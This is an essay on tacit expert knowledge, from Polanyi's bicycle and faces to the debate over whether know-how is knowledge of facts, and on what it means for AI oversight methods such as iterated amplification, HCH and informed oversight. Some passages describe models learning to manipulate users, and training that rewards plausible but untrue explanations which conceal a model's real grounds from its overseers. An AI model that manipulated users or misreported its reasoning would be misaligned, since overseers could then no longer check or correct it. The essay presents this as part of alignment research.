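# Tacit expert knowledge in people and in AI models, and what it means for oversight by breaking tasks into steps

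## What does amplification need people to be able to do?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it in chess players, doctors, craftsmen and laboratory workers, mostly to understand human skill. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) research because some researchers hope to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors by having people split hard judgements into small pieces that a person can handle or check. The best-known plan of this kind is iterated amplification. How much it can achieve depends partly on how much expert skill is lost when judgements are split, and on whether an AI model's own knowledge can be expressed in pieces that a person can follow.

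Suppose an experienced programmer reads a colleague's code and is sure it will be hard to maintain. Asked why, the programmer points to a long function and an oddly named variable, but admits that fixing both would not change this judgment. The judgment is based on years of working with code that aged well or badly, and the programmer's past predictions of this kind have usually been right.

Trained models can be in a similar position. In 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that deep-learning models could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which specialists do not generally think a human reader can do. The predictions held up across clinics, types of scan and patient populations. Disease and body build predicted race only weakly, and no single feature of the images explained the accuracy, though many features together might explain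 part of it. In a later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well, but race less accurately and not reliably from one institution to the next. They apparently predicted race from known traits that differ between racial groups in large samples. So at least some predictions of this kind may have ordinary grounds, even where one team of researchers has failed to identify them.

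In a more recent case, from April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 part of an unpublished political column and asked who wrote it. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words of Unpublished* (2026), the model named Piper from 125 words, and a friend got the same result on another computer. Other AI models generally guessed wrong. Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model also identified her from high school writing and from genres in which she had never published. In the tests that *Claude knows who you are* describes, however, the model recognised one blogger from a long extract of a post but not from much shorter ones. Anyone who knows who wrote a text can confirm the model's answer at once, but these tests do not show which features of the prose reveal the author.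 A contributor to *Claude doesn't know who you are* compared this with people, most of whom seem to have social perceptions that their conscious thought can only partly reach.

### Iterated amplification

To train a model, developers need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, called a training signal. The rules of Go supply one for that game, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs. But nobody can look at a proposed economic policy, or at all the traffic on a large computer network, and reliably judge how well an AI system has done. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers often use a measurable stand-in instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that optimises hard for it may learn to manipulate the users. Iterated amplification is meant to build a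 better signal from judgements that people can make.

1. A person, H, receives a question. Instead of answering it straight away, H writes a smaller question whose answer would help, and the current model, X, answers that. H asks several such subquestions, reads the answers and then writes an answer to the original question.
2. A separate model learns to imitate H's part: which subquestions to ask, and how to turn the replies into an overall answer. This stand-in can then take H's place on many more questions than H has time for.
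3. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. It learns to give in one go the answer that H, or the stand-in, reached with the help of several copies of X.
4. The round begins again, with the improved X as the helper.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version of amplification, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

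At the start X answers at random, so its replies are useless and H answers a few easy questions unaided. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. At each stage, H working with copies of X has to do somewhat better than X alone, or X has nothing to learn. A small improvement is enough, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, even if dividing the work is very inefficient.

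Christiano and colleagues illustrate the splitting with a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. One could train a model to imitate people's opinions of such designs, but the opinions may be poor, and waiting to see which system does better takes about ten years. Under amplification, H asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions splits again. Comparing usefulness involves the needs of particular groups of riders, likely capacity, delays and waiting times, and comparing cost involves construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then weighs the replies, which involves values as well as facts, such as how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit. Nobody has to write those values down as a rule, because the model learns them from how H combines the answers.

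The tree of subquestions is used only to produce training data. The model X learns from the finished answers, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it may learn to solve a task in a completely different way from the person who split it up, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. One benefit is speed, since splitting an interesting problem into independent parts is often much less efficient than thinking about it all at once. The trained model therefore doesn't have to work step by step, as long as people and their helpers could reach the training answers that way.

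Their experiments covered five small computing tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied dozens of times. To learn where the item lands after 20 shuffles, H asks where it lands after 10, then asks the same question from that position. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks almost as fast as with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But H was a hand-written program, and the researchers already knew how to split the tasks. The results show that the training loop can work, but not whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

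### HCH and factored cognition

If every round of training went perfectly, amplification would produce what Paul Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH answers every question exactly as a person, Hugh, would if he could consult HCH. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, without end. In the shorthand above, HCH is a model M for which M = Amp(M), meaning that Hugh with access to M gives the same answers as M alone.

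HCH is easier to picture as a tree of people. The person at the top receives the question and passes smaller questions to people one level down, who do the same. Each perfect round of amplification adds a level. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, a tree with four levels below the top contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people. HCH is a thought experiment that separates two ways amplification might give poor results. Training may fail to reproduce the tree's answers, or the tree itself may give poor answers, which better training would not fix.

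The hope that the tree gives good answers depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can do difficult thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks. In 2018 researchers at Ought, a non-profit organisation, designed workspaces to try it out. Each participant sees one question and can write notes, send out subquestions or reply. Participants have perhaps 15 minutes each and know only as much about the other workspaces as the questions and replies contain. The time limit is meant to stop anyone from building up an understanding of the whole problem that isn't written down.

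Amplification requires a person who faces a hard question to find easier ones that bear on it, and to word each so that someone who sees nothing else can work on it. People must be able to answer the smallest questions outright, then notice when answers conflict and decide what overall answer they support. The skill must therefore be decomposable, meaning that people can split it into tasks that each of them can do without seeing the whole. It need not be articulable, meaning that its owner can state it in words another person could use, because the model will still learn from answers that people give by feel and can't explain.

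Debate is a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge until their disagreement narrows to a point the judge can check. In amplification, independent copies of the model answer the subquestions, whereas in debate one of the debaters answers them and is rewarded in training for defending its side.

### What the overseer has to know

In the method described so far, the model only imitates answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many important uses, the person and the helpers would instead score what the model does, and developers would train it to get high scores. The person with helpers then becomes an overseer, who must judge actions the model came up with itself.

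To judge a model's action, an overseer needs more than a clear view of it. If a model defends a computer network, the overseer can watch every bit it sends and still miss that one harmless-looking sequence lets an attacker in. If a model paints, a judge who sees only the canvas cannot tell an original work from a close copy of a picture in the training data. Christiano uses the term informed oversight for the requirement that the overseer be able to find out everything the model knows that bears on how good its action is. This is less than a full understanding of the model's workings, since much of what goes on inside it has no bearing on the action.

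To say that a model "knows" something is shorthand. In *Towards formalizing universality* the idea is that an outsider ascribes beliefs to a computation in any reasonable way, for example by inferring from a chess program's moves that it rates a line of play as good for Black. The essay then sets a standard for being better informed. Let E₁ and E₂ be the expectations of two systems, here the overseer's and the model's, and let E be those of an onlooker. The overseer's system dominates the model if, for every quantity X and whatever facts Φ about the two systems' beliefs the onlooker learns,

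E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

Suppose the overseer's system estimates a 30% chance of a network breach and the model estimates 70%. If the equation holds for an onlooker, they will still say 30% after learning both figures, because the overseer's estimate already accounts for whatever was useful in the model's. This definition is preliminary, and it depends on the onlooker, so the same overseer may meet the standard for one person but not for another.

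The obstacle is that a model may have learned things its developers can't reliably get it to report, which Christiano calls inaccessible information. Suppose a model predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can train it for accuracy because they can check each prediction against what Alice says. A good predictor may well contain a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, because that picture improves the predictions. But nobody can look up what Alice is thinking, so there is no way to check the model's answers to that question.

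Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set that contains everything reachable by direct checking or by transfer. Direct checking can draw on other accessible information. Transfer happens when the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives further answers. For example, a weather model that accurately forecasts tomorrow's weather may also forecast next month's. All other information is inaccessible. How something appears is often accessible when how it actually is isn't, as with the balance on a bank statement and the money a person could really spend.

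Asking a model to explain itself and rewarding good explanations may not reveal the real grounds for its predictions. *Introduction to inaccessible information* illustrates this with an invented case. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because it has picked up that he refuses it every third day, and today is one of those days. The explanation that Bob dislikes ice cream in cold weather, and that today is cold, sounds better. If the person giving the reward cannot tell which explanation is true, training may favour the more convincing one and leave the model's real grounds unstated. This can happen even when the real grounds are easy to put into words, as "every third day" is.

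### Expert and questioner, model and overseer

In the comparison between human expertise and AI oversight, the expert corresponds to the model and the person questioning the expert to the overseer. The programmer's verdict on the code corresponds to the model's output, the programmer's past successes to the model's accuracy on questions that people can check, and the reasons the programmer gives under questioning to the explanations the model learns to produce. In both cases the questioner wants to examine the grounds for the verdict, but gets the verdict and a track record instead. The comparison does not explain why the grounds stay hidden. A person may be unaware of them, while a model may fail to report them only because training does not reward a true report over a plausible one.

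Amplification also uses human experts inside the tree, and their skills may be lost when the work is split up, regardless of what the model knows. The programmer formed a view of the code by reading all of it, with years of other code in mind, and a tree of participants who each see one function for 15 minutes may not arrive at that view. Ought's researchers gave the example of an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has spent weeks building up concepts on easier problems, and the tree must somehow replace those weeks with written questions and answers. The loss could be greatest in low-bandwidth oversight, a version of amplification that shows each person only a very small piece of information at a time for security.

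The other worry is that the model's knowledge may not break down into steps. However well people divide their own work, they and their helpers would then never reach what the model has learned from its data. Informed oversight would fail, and the overseer would have to score actions whose merits the model can predict better than the overseer can.

Either problem could occur without the other. People might be able to break everything they can do into steps, while a model trained on far more text or images than anyone could take in might hold patterns that no series of small questions would recover. Studies of chess masters, doctors and craftsmen are therefore direct evidence about whether human skill is lost when tasks are broken up, but they apply to a model's knowledge only to the extent that it resembles human expertise.

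## What is tacit knowledge?

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and summed it up in the later book as "we can know more than we can tell". He was first interested in science. He thought that no set of rules accounts for how scientists hit on good ideas, and that they often succeed by going against the accepted rules. He looked for an explanation in ordinary perception, where people also get things right without knowing how.

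### From the parts to the whole

If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer. Without the paper, it seems to stay the same size. Polanyi (1966) explains in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that the paper hides things at the edge of the visual field that the viewer normally uses, without looking at them, to judge the finger's size.

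In Polanyi's terms, the viewer has focal awareness of the finger and subsidiary awareness of the surroundings. Focal awareness is of what we attend to, and subsidiary awareness is of what we rely on to attend to something else. Tacit knowing joins the two, as a person relies on the particulars to attend to the whole they make up.

Polanyi's best-known example is recognising faces. We can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't tell how, because we rely on the features to see the person. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness chose the nearest matches. The assembled picture served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, but he recognised the accomplice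 in a film of the man walking.

Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, yet can't state the principles of staying balanced. At the other extreme, people in one experiment learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

A person who focuses on the particulars stops relying on them, and this can disrupt the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse his movement, and a word repeated twenty times with attention to the lips and tongue loses its meaning. But Polanyi did not think analysis always does lasting harm. Studies of a skilled worker's movements can identify some elements of the skill and help in training, provided the learner then puts them back together. This remedy is harder to apply in a tree of people answering subquestions,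 because the person who combines the answers has usually not examined the parts.

### The bicycle

A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi gives the rule that the rider in effect follows. To correct a tilt, steer into a curve on the side towards which the bicycle is falling, with a radius r that is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle of tilt α:

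r ∝ v²/α

The rule follows from elementary mechanics. For a small tilt, gravity tips the rider over with an acceleration of about gα, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and α is the tilt in radians. Riding at speed v in a curve of radius r pushes the rider the other way with an acceleration of v²/r. The two balance when r = v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second and a tilt of five degrees, the curve should have a radius of about 29 metres. At twice the speed, the radius should be four times as large.

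Nobody learns to ride from this formula. The rider would have to estimate two quantities and do a division several times a second, and the formula gives the curve but not the handlebar movements that produce it. Even a simple, correct instruction may not help. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* retells the story of Destin Sandlin, an expert rider whose friends built a bicycle with a gear that turned the wheel the opposite way from the handlebar. Sandlin knew exactly what had changed but needed eight months of daily practice to ride it, and by then could no longer ride a normal bicycle. That skill came back in 15 minutes.

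People can teach cycling, but Polanyi argues that the teacher's instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and that in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. He also argues that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a driving manual is useless to a reader who can't connect its words with a car. This much broader claim is less of a worry for amplification. Every written question depends on the reader's grasp of language, but the people who answer the questions already share that.

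### Three kinds, and what a machine could do

The sociologist Harry Collins sorted the reasons why people can't tell others what they know into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins found a good deal of it in his studies of laboratories. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. But a developing science keeps producing more of it, as Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*.

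Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can't use in explicit form because of the limits of the human body and brain. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins observes that a robot with much faster reactions might ride by following Polanyi's formula. Skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they learned as beginners, but following explicit rules would not slow down a machine.

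Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals only "borrow" it, as Collins puts it in an article that the blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes. Language is an example, since no single speaker decides how it changes. Riding a bicycle in traffic is another, because the rider has to know what other road users will expect and tolerate. Collins also argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Most real skills, including the baker's and the cyclist's, involve all three kinds at once.

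A machine could therefore overcome the relational and somatic kinds in principle. Collins thinks nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present knowledge won't be enough. He does not rule out that someone will one day find a scientific explanation of the social.

Collins has partly changed the view he set out before large language models. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks come closer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, because they learn from a society's own language instead of from rules that programmers extracted from experts. He thinks they still lack an upbringing in a family and spoken conversation in small groups whose members trust each other.

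Collins and Thorne support this with a study of gravitational-wave physicists. Collins had sent them a paper from the fringe of their field. One of them praised its text and equations, yet the physicists chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper read to them like a typical crank's attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly through talk that language models lack access to. But the physicists gave most of their reasons when Collins asked, and a program could look up some of them, such as the author's publication record. They left unstated how much each reason should count. Models may not always lack access to the talk either, since Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model among such physicists to learn from it.

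### Does a group really share hidden knowledge?

The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that Collins confuses "collective" with "social", and that evidence of people interacting and learning from one another does not show that the group knows anything beyond what its members have learned. Two cyclists in the same city might anticipate cars from different cues, each learned from their own near misses, and still ride in ways that suit each other and the drivers.

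Turner (2012) argues in *Making the Tacit Explicit* that people who explain a skill construct a statement for a particular audience, using their ability to understand other people, rather than retrieving sentence-like content already in their heads. If so, the same expert could give two interviewers different explanations, and neither would be closer to anything stored in the expert's head. A person who wants an expert's knowledge in writing should then ask whether the statement is useful to its reader.

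Collins defends the social by comparing it to gravity, which nobody can see or touch but which has evident consequences. He is content to use the social as an explanation without being able to explain it. He also has a test, the Imitation Game, in which an outsider tries to pass as a member of a group while a real member asks the questions. Pretending to belong to a group with its own tacit understandings is much harder than pretending to have brown hair, which takes only a lie. After decades among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins twice passed convincingly as one of them. The test is good evidence that members acquire something outsiders lack. Turner could accept that, however, since similar experience would lead people to similar answers even if they shared no single body of knowledge.

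Other defenders hold that what a person tacitly knows is simply a way of doing something. Turner (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism*, objects that this excludes most of Polanyi's examples and comes closer to redefining tacit knowledge than explaining it. The defence draws on a wider dispute over whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge from knowledge of facts, as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued.

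### How strong is "cannot"?

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell could mean either that we can't tell at a particular time or that we can't ever. It also matters who is doing the telling and by what means.

In the weakest sense, knowledge is tacit if the person who has it cannot put it into words now. They may never have had to explain it, or may not know which part the listener is missing, and better questions could draw it out. Collins's relational tacit knowledge is an example.

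A stronger claim is that nobody can put tacit knowledge into words through introspection. Cyclists cannot discover r ∝ v²/α by reflecting on the experience of riding. Physicists can derive it, and motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill that the performer could not name.

The strongest claim about tacit knowledge is that nobody can put it into words by any method. This is very hard to establish, because a new method could succeed even if every earlier one has failed. Even Collins claims only that no method is in sight for collective knowledge.

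Collins treats the prospect of a robot cyclist as showing that cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The critique also objects to this, because a robot's ability should make no difference to what a human rider knows. It concludes that Collins has confused knowledge with the task, since a rule for the task may exist while the rider's own knowledge stays as tacit as before.

The existence of a rule could still help amplification, because the tree of people does not need to reproduce an expert's own method. Any method its members can write down and follow would work. But a machine that performs the task is not enough, because an overseer needs a statement in words or symbols that a person can use. Although Collins counts building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit, face-recognition software may use millions of numbers that no person could use to recognise anyone.

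### Five properties that come apart

Being unable to say what one knows is only one of five properties that people may have in mind when they call knowledge tacit. The knower may also be unaware of what they are relying on. They may be unable to break the skill down into tasks for separate people. They may be unable to justify the result with reasons that someone else could check. And they may be unable to pass the skill on, even by example and practice. For a typical adult, five familiar abilities compare roughly like this:

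| | Unaware of it? | Unable to say it? | Unable to break it down? | Unable to justify it? | Unable to pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recognising a face | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Riding a bicycle | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Does not arise | No |
| A native speaker's grammar | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| A feel for good prose | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No, but slow |

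Mental arithmetic has none of the five. To multiply 17 by 24, a person can work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Two strangers could each do one of the multiplications without knowing what it was for, and anyone can check each step.

Someone who recognises a face can give few reasons for the judgement, but other people can often check it by asking the person's name. A judgement can therefore be checkable even when the person making it can't justify it. The police slides show that witnesses can choose features one at a time, with some loss. They are an imperfect test of breaking the skill down, because the witness had to rebuild a face from memory instead of recognising one in view.

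A cyclist who stays upright has succeeded and doesn't need to justify anything. Cycling is easy to pass on through practice but hard to break into parts because, as Polanyi notes, learning the parts doesn't teach someone how to coordinate them.

Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" and find "a red big bus" odd, often without having noticed that adjectives have a usual order. Most can't explain why, except to say that it sounds wrong. Linguists have written down many such rules by collecting speakers' judgements, even though most speakers couldn't find these rules by introspection.

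A feel for good prose is nearly the opposite. An editor knows they are making a judgement and can often name a weakness, such as a paragraph that repeats the one before it. But much of what they respond to, like pace or a change of tone, exists only across several pages, so the judgement cannot be split into smaller parts even when the editor can say what is wrong.

People can pass on all five abilities, and they teach most of them more through example and practice than through explanation. Amplification also works from examples, so it should have little trouble with grammar. Speakers are largely unaware of the grammar they use, but a participant who sees one sentence can judge it immediately. The editor can explain much more of their skill, but is harder to replace with participants who each see a single paragraph.

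## Is knowing how to do something a matter of knowing facts?

A cyclist can stay upright without having heard of Polanyi's rule about speed and tilt. Philosophers agree that this cyclist knows how to ride, but disagree about what that knowledge consists of. Intellectualists hold that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge (knowledge of facts). On this view, the cyclist knows some fact about riding, though not Polanyi's rule. Anti-intellectualists hold that know-how is something else, usually a kind of ability.

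Leading intellectualists don't think their view implies that people could write any skill down as a list of facts and hand the facts out one at a time, though that would suit amplification very well. Their reason comes from how they answer Gilbert Ryle.

Cath's *Knowing How* (2019) divides the view that philosophers took from Ryle into two claims: know-how is not a kind of knowledge of facts, and it is a kind of ability or disposition. Few philosophers questioned either claim for decades, until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against both in a 2001 paper, also called *Knowing How*.

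### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that doing something intelligently means doing two things, first considering a truth or rule about what to do and then carrying it out. He thought that an intelligent person does one thing in a certain manner, just as a tidy room doesn't need an extra piece of furniture to make it tidy. A strong chess player could tell a weak opponent every rule and tip they can think of, and the opponent could memorise them all and still play badly, because the right tip doesn't come to mind when it matters or because the opponent can't see how to apply it.

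Ryle's main argument is a regress, a chain of requirements that never ends. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a survey of the debate, includes a version with three premises:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their know-how for doing it.
2. Know-how consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must consider that fact.

Suppose a man swims out to save someone from drowning. By premise 1 he uses know-how, and by premise 2 this is knowledge of a fact, perhaps that a rescuer should approach from behind. By premise 3 he must consider that fact. But considering a fact is also something he does, so it takes know-how too, which means he must know and consider another fact, and so on without end. He could therefore never begin the rescue. Since people do rescue each other, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

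In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) explains why considering a fact takes skill. The rescuer has to think of a maxim that fits the situation, not a cooking recipe. If choosing a maxim sensibly always required considering another maxim first, nobody could start. In the earlier paper, he compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

Critics usually deny premise 3. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, without saying so to themselves. Stanley and Williamson also restrict premise 1 to intentional actions, since a clumsy person who falls over uses no know-how, unlike a clown who falls on purpose. A driver who brakes at a red light need not intend to consider the fact that the light is red. If people can consider a fact without intending to, doing so requires no know-how,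 and the chain stops after one link.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that people may consider facts unconsciously, and that an unconscious act can still be intentional. That is possible, but nobody has given a good reason to think it happens every time someone uses what they know, so the argument in this form probably fails. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to show only that people can act on knowledge without first considering it, in which case Ginet agrees with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* also warns that recent writers have misappropriated Ryle's arguments.

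Later versions of the regress don't need premise 3. One says that a person who uses a fact must know how to use it. Stanley answers that if using a fact is an act that takes further know-how, then using know-how should be one too, so Ryle faces the same regress. Brian Weatherson's version concerns a driver who remembers to check the blind spot before reversing. Remembering to check is intelligent but not intentional, so the restriction to intentional actions doesn't exclude it. Intellectualists can reply that the remembering is a sign of the driver's know-how but was not guided by it. They then need some other explanation of why the right fact came to mind at the right moment, as it did not for the weak chess player.

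Another of Ryle's arguments comes from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise and still can't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises of this kind will not help. So when work is broken into steps for checking, the checker has to be able to see for themselves that each step follows, however small it is.

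In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) applies the regress to written instructions. Following assembly instructions is itself a skill, since the reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If every skill required instructions, the reader would need instructions for following instructions, and so on without end, so people must exercise some skills without instructions. This is no more of a problem for amplification than its reliance on a shared language, so long as the participants can all see when one line follows from another. The regress doesn't show whether such shared skills are enough to rebuild an expert's judgement.

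### Knowing a way, and thinking of it practically

Stanley and Williamson base their own account on grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" means that Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where is her piano?" They treat "Mary knows how to play the piano" in the same way. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, summarises intellectualism as the view that a person who knows how to do something knows a true answer to the question of how they themselves could do it. One answer is enough, since a cook with a single pasta recipe knows how to make pasta. For a person S and an activity φ:

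S knows how to φ if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to φ.

Other languages complicate the argument. In French, "Marie sait nager" literally means "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and the Russian verb for know-how, *umetj*, is never followed by a question. Defenders reply that such sentences could be true in the same circumstances as the English ones. Noë makes the more basic objection that Ryle was describing minds, and the grammar of sentences about knowledge may be a poor guide to minds.

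The definition is also incomplete. A swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." If the beginner believes this, they know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim, but they still cannot swim.

Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the person must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire, and doesn't realise that he is the man. He believes that "that man" has burning trousers. When he realises that the man is himself, he is thinking of the same man with the same problem, but in a new way that leads him to reach for water. On Stanley and Williamson's view, the beginner and the swimmer likewise know the same fact about the same way of swimming, but only the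 swimmer thinks of it in the practical way that guides the strokes.

In 2002 John Koethe objected that if thinking of a way "practically" just means thinking of it as someone who knows how to do it, the definition uses the know-how it was meant to explain. Stanley and Williamson admitted that describing the practical mode informatively was a substantial task, but said they could at least prove that it exists. Noë thinks their proof is circular, because there are independent reasons to say that both beliefs concern the same fact in John's case, while the only reason to say so about the beginner and the swimmer is that intellectualism requires it. Noë adds that even if the account is right, it keeps Ryle's distinction under another name, since practical knowledge of a fact still differs from the ordinary kind.

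Intellectualists have made two main replies. Stanley later relied on the word "could". He suggests that the beginner learns how they could swim after training, but needs to know how they could swim with their body as it is now. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) also argues that people find intellectualism surprising only because they wrongly think of factual knowledge as purely contemplative, when it can be directly involved in action. Ephraim Glick challenges the argument about "could" with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. Someone shows her a recording from the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim now. She correctly believes this, but she would drown if thrown into the pool. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry therefore concludes that intellectualists can hardly do without practical modes.

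Pavese tries to make practical modes less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can perform and combines them. A machine that can add but not multiply can compute 17 × 24 by adding 17 to a running total 24 times, but it can't follow an instruction simply to multiply. Likewise, a person thinks of a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can carry out. This makes the idea clearer and explains why the swimmer can swim and the beginner can't. It doesn't fully answer Koethe, because the smallest operations are still things a person is simply able to do. Intellectualists could accept that and say that only complex abilities need explaining.

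### Know-how without ability, and ability without know-how

Stanley and Williamson also argued that know-how is different from ability. They imagined a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident. She can no longer play, but she still seems to know how. They also described a ski instructor who knows how to do a difficult jump but can't do it.

Noë compares the pianist's arms to her piano. A pianist without a piano can't play either, but she still has the ability and only lacks something she needs to use it. Noë thinks the claim that the amputee keeps her ability becomes less convincing as the years pass, partly because the brain reorganises itself after an amputation and may lose the basis of the skill. Noë thinks the instructor may know only how the jump is done, which is different from knowing how to do it. If she used to jump well and is now too old or injured, she is in the same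 position as the pianist. Noë's distinction seems right, and recent intellectualists have moved towards it by accepting that know-how goes together with some kind of ability.

Both sides agree that ability alone is not enough for know-how. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie smokes to annoy Joe, who doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the way she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet. Susie reliably annoys Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she doesn't know that the tapping bothers him. Intellectualists explain such cases by saying that acting intentionally requires knowing the means. Someone who cuts the right wire by luck, for example, has not intentionally defused a bomb. Kieran Setiya objects that a person recovering from paralysis can intentionally clench a fist while doubting that it will work. Intellectualists answer that even a high enough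 degree of confidence can amount to knowledge.

Ryle also objected that know-how comes in degrees, while knowledge of a fact does not. Someone can partly know how to repair an engine, but nobody partly knows that Turin is in Italy. Pavese replies that knowledge of answers comes in degrees too. A host who knows only that Ana and Ben came to a party knows in part who came, and a second host may have a better answer. Learning a skill gradually could then mean learning more parts of a practical answer. This works well for learning the separate strokes in tennis. It is less natural when a player with a good backhand slowly develops a steadier aim, since it is hard to say what new fact that player learns.

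### H.M. and the star in the mirror

To treat severe epilepsy in a patient known as H.M., surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterward, he could not form new memories of facts or events. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported having him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of the task and it did not feel familiar.

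Neuroscientists took this as evidence that the brain stores facts and skills in separate systems, often called declarative and procedural memory. If the procedural system stores know-how and H.M. could not retain new facts, then at least some know-how is not knowledge of facts. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak 2008) offers amnesia as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's view.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every day, which he remembered while he was drawing and forgot afterwards. In a later experiment, Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could work out by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when somebody explained the tools again each time. Stanley and Krakauer remark that a tennis player who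 had to be told what a racket was would not count as skilled.

They conclude that skill has two components. One is knowledge of facts, including what to do to start an action and which action suits the situation. The other is motor acuity, their term for movements becoming smoother and less variable with practice. They compare this to how people get better at judging the angle of a line at the edge of their vision. H.M. and the other patients improved only in acuity.

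This is a good answer to the claim that H.M. acquired a whole skill without facts. It doesn't make acuity factual knowledge, and Stanley and Krakauer don't claim that it does. An anti-intellectualist can therefore say that part of knowing how to draw in a mirror is not knowledge of facts. Cath suggests that the procedural part may be necessary for know-how without being part of it, whereas Pavese counts it as a practical representation that does not involve concepts. Once both sides accept that practice improves something other than knowledge of ordinary facts, much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as know-how.

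### The present state of the debate

Few philosophers now think know-how is simply an ability. Anti-intellectualists now hold several more demanding views. David Löwenstein calls it an ability to do something intelligently, guided by one's understanding of the activity, and Edward Craig calls it an ability to teach others. Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks it is an ability to produce the right answers to the question of how to do something.

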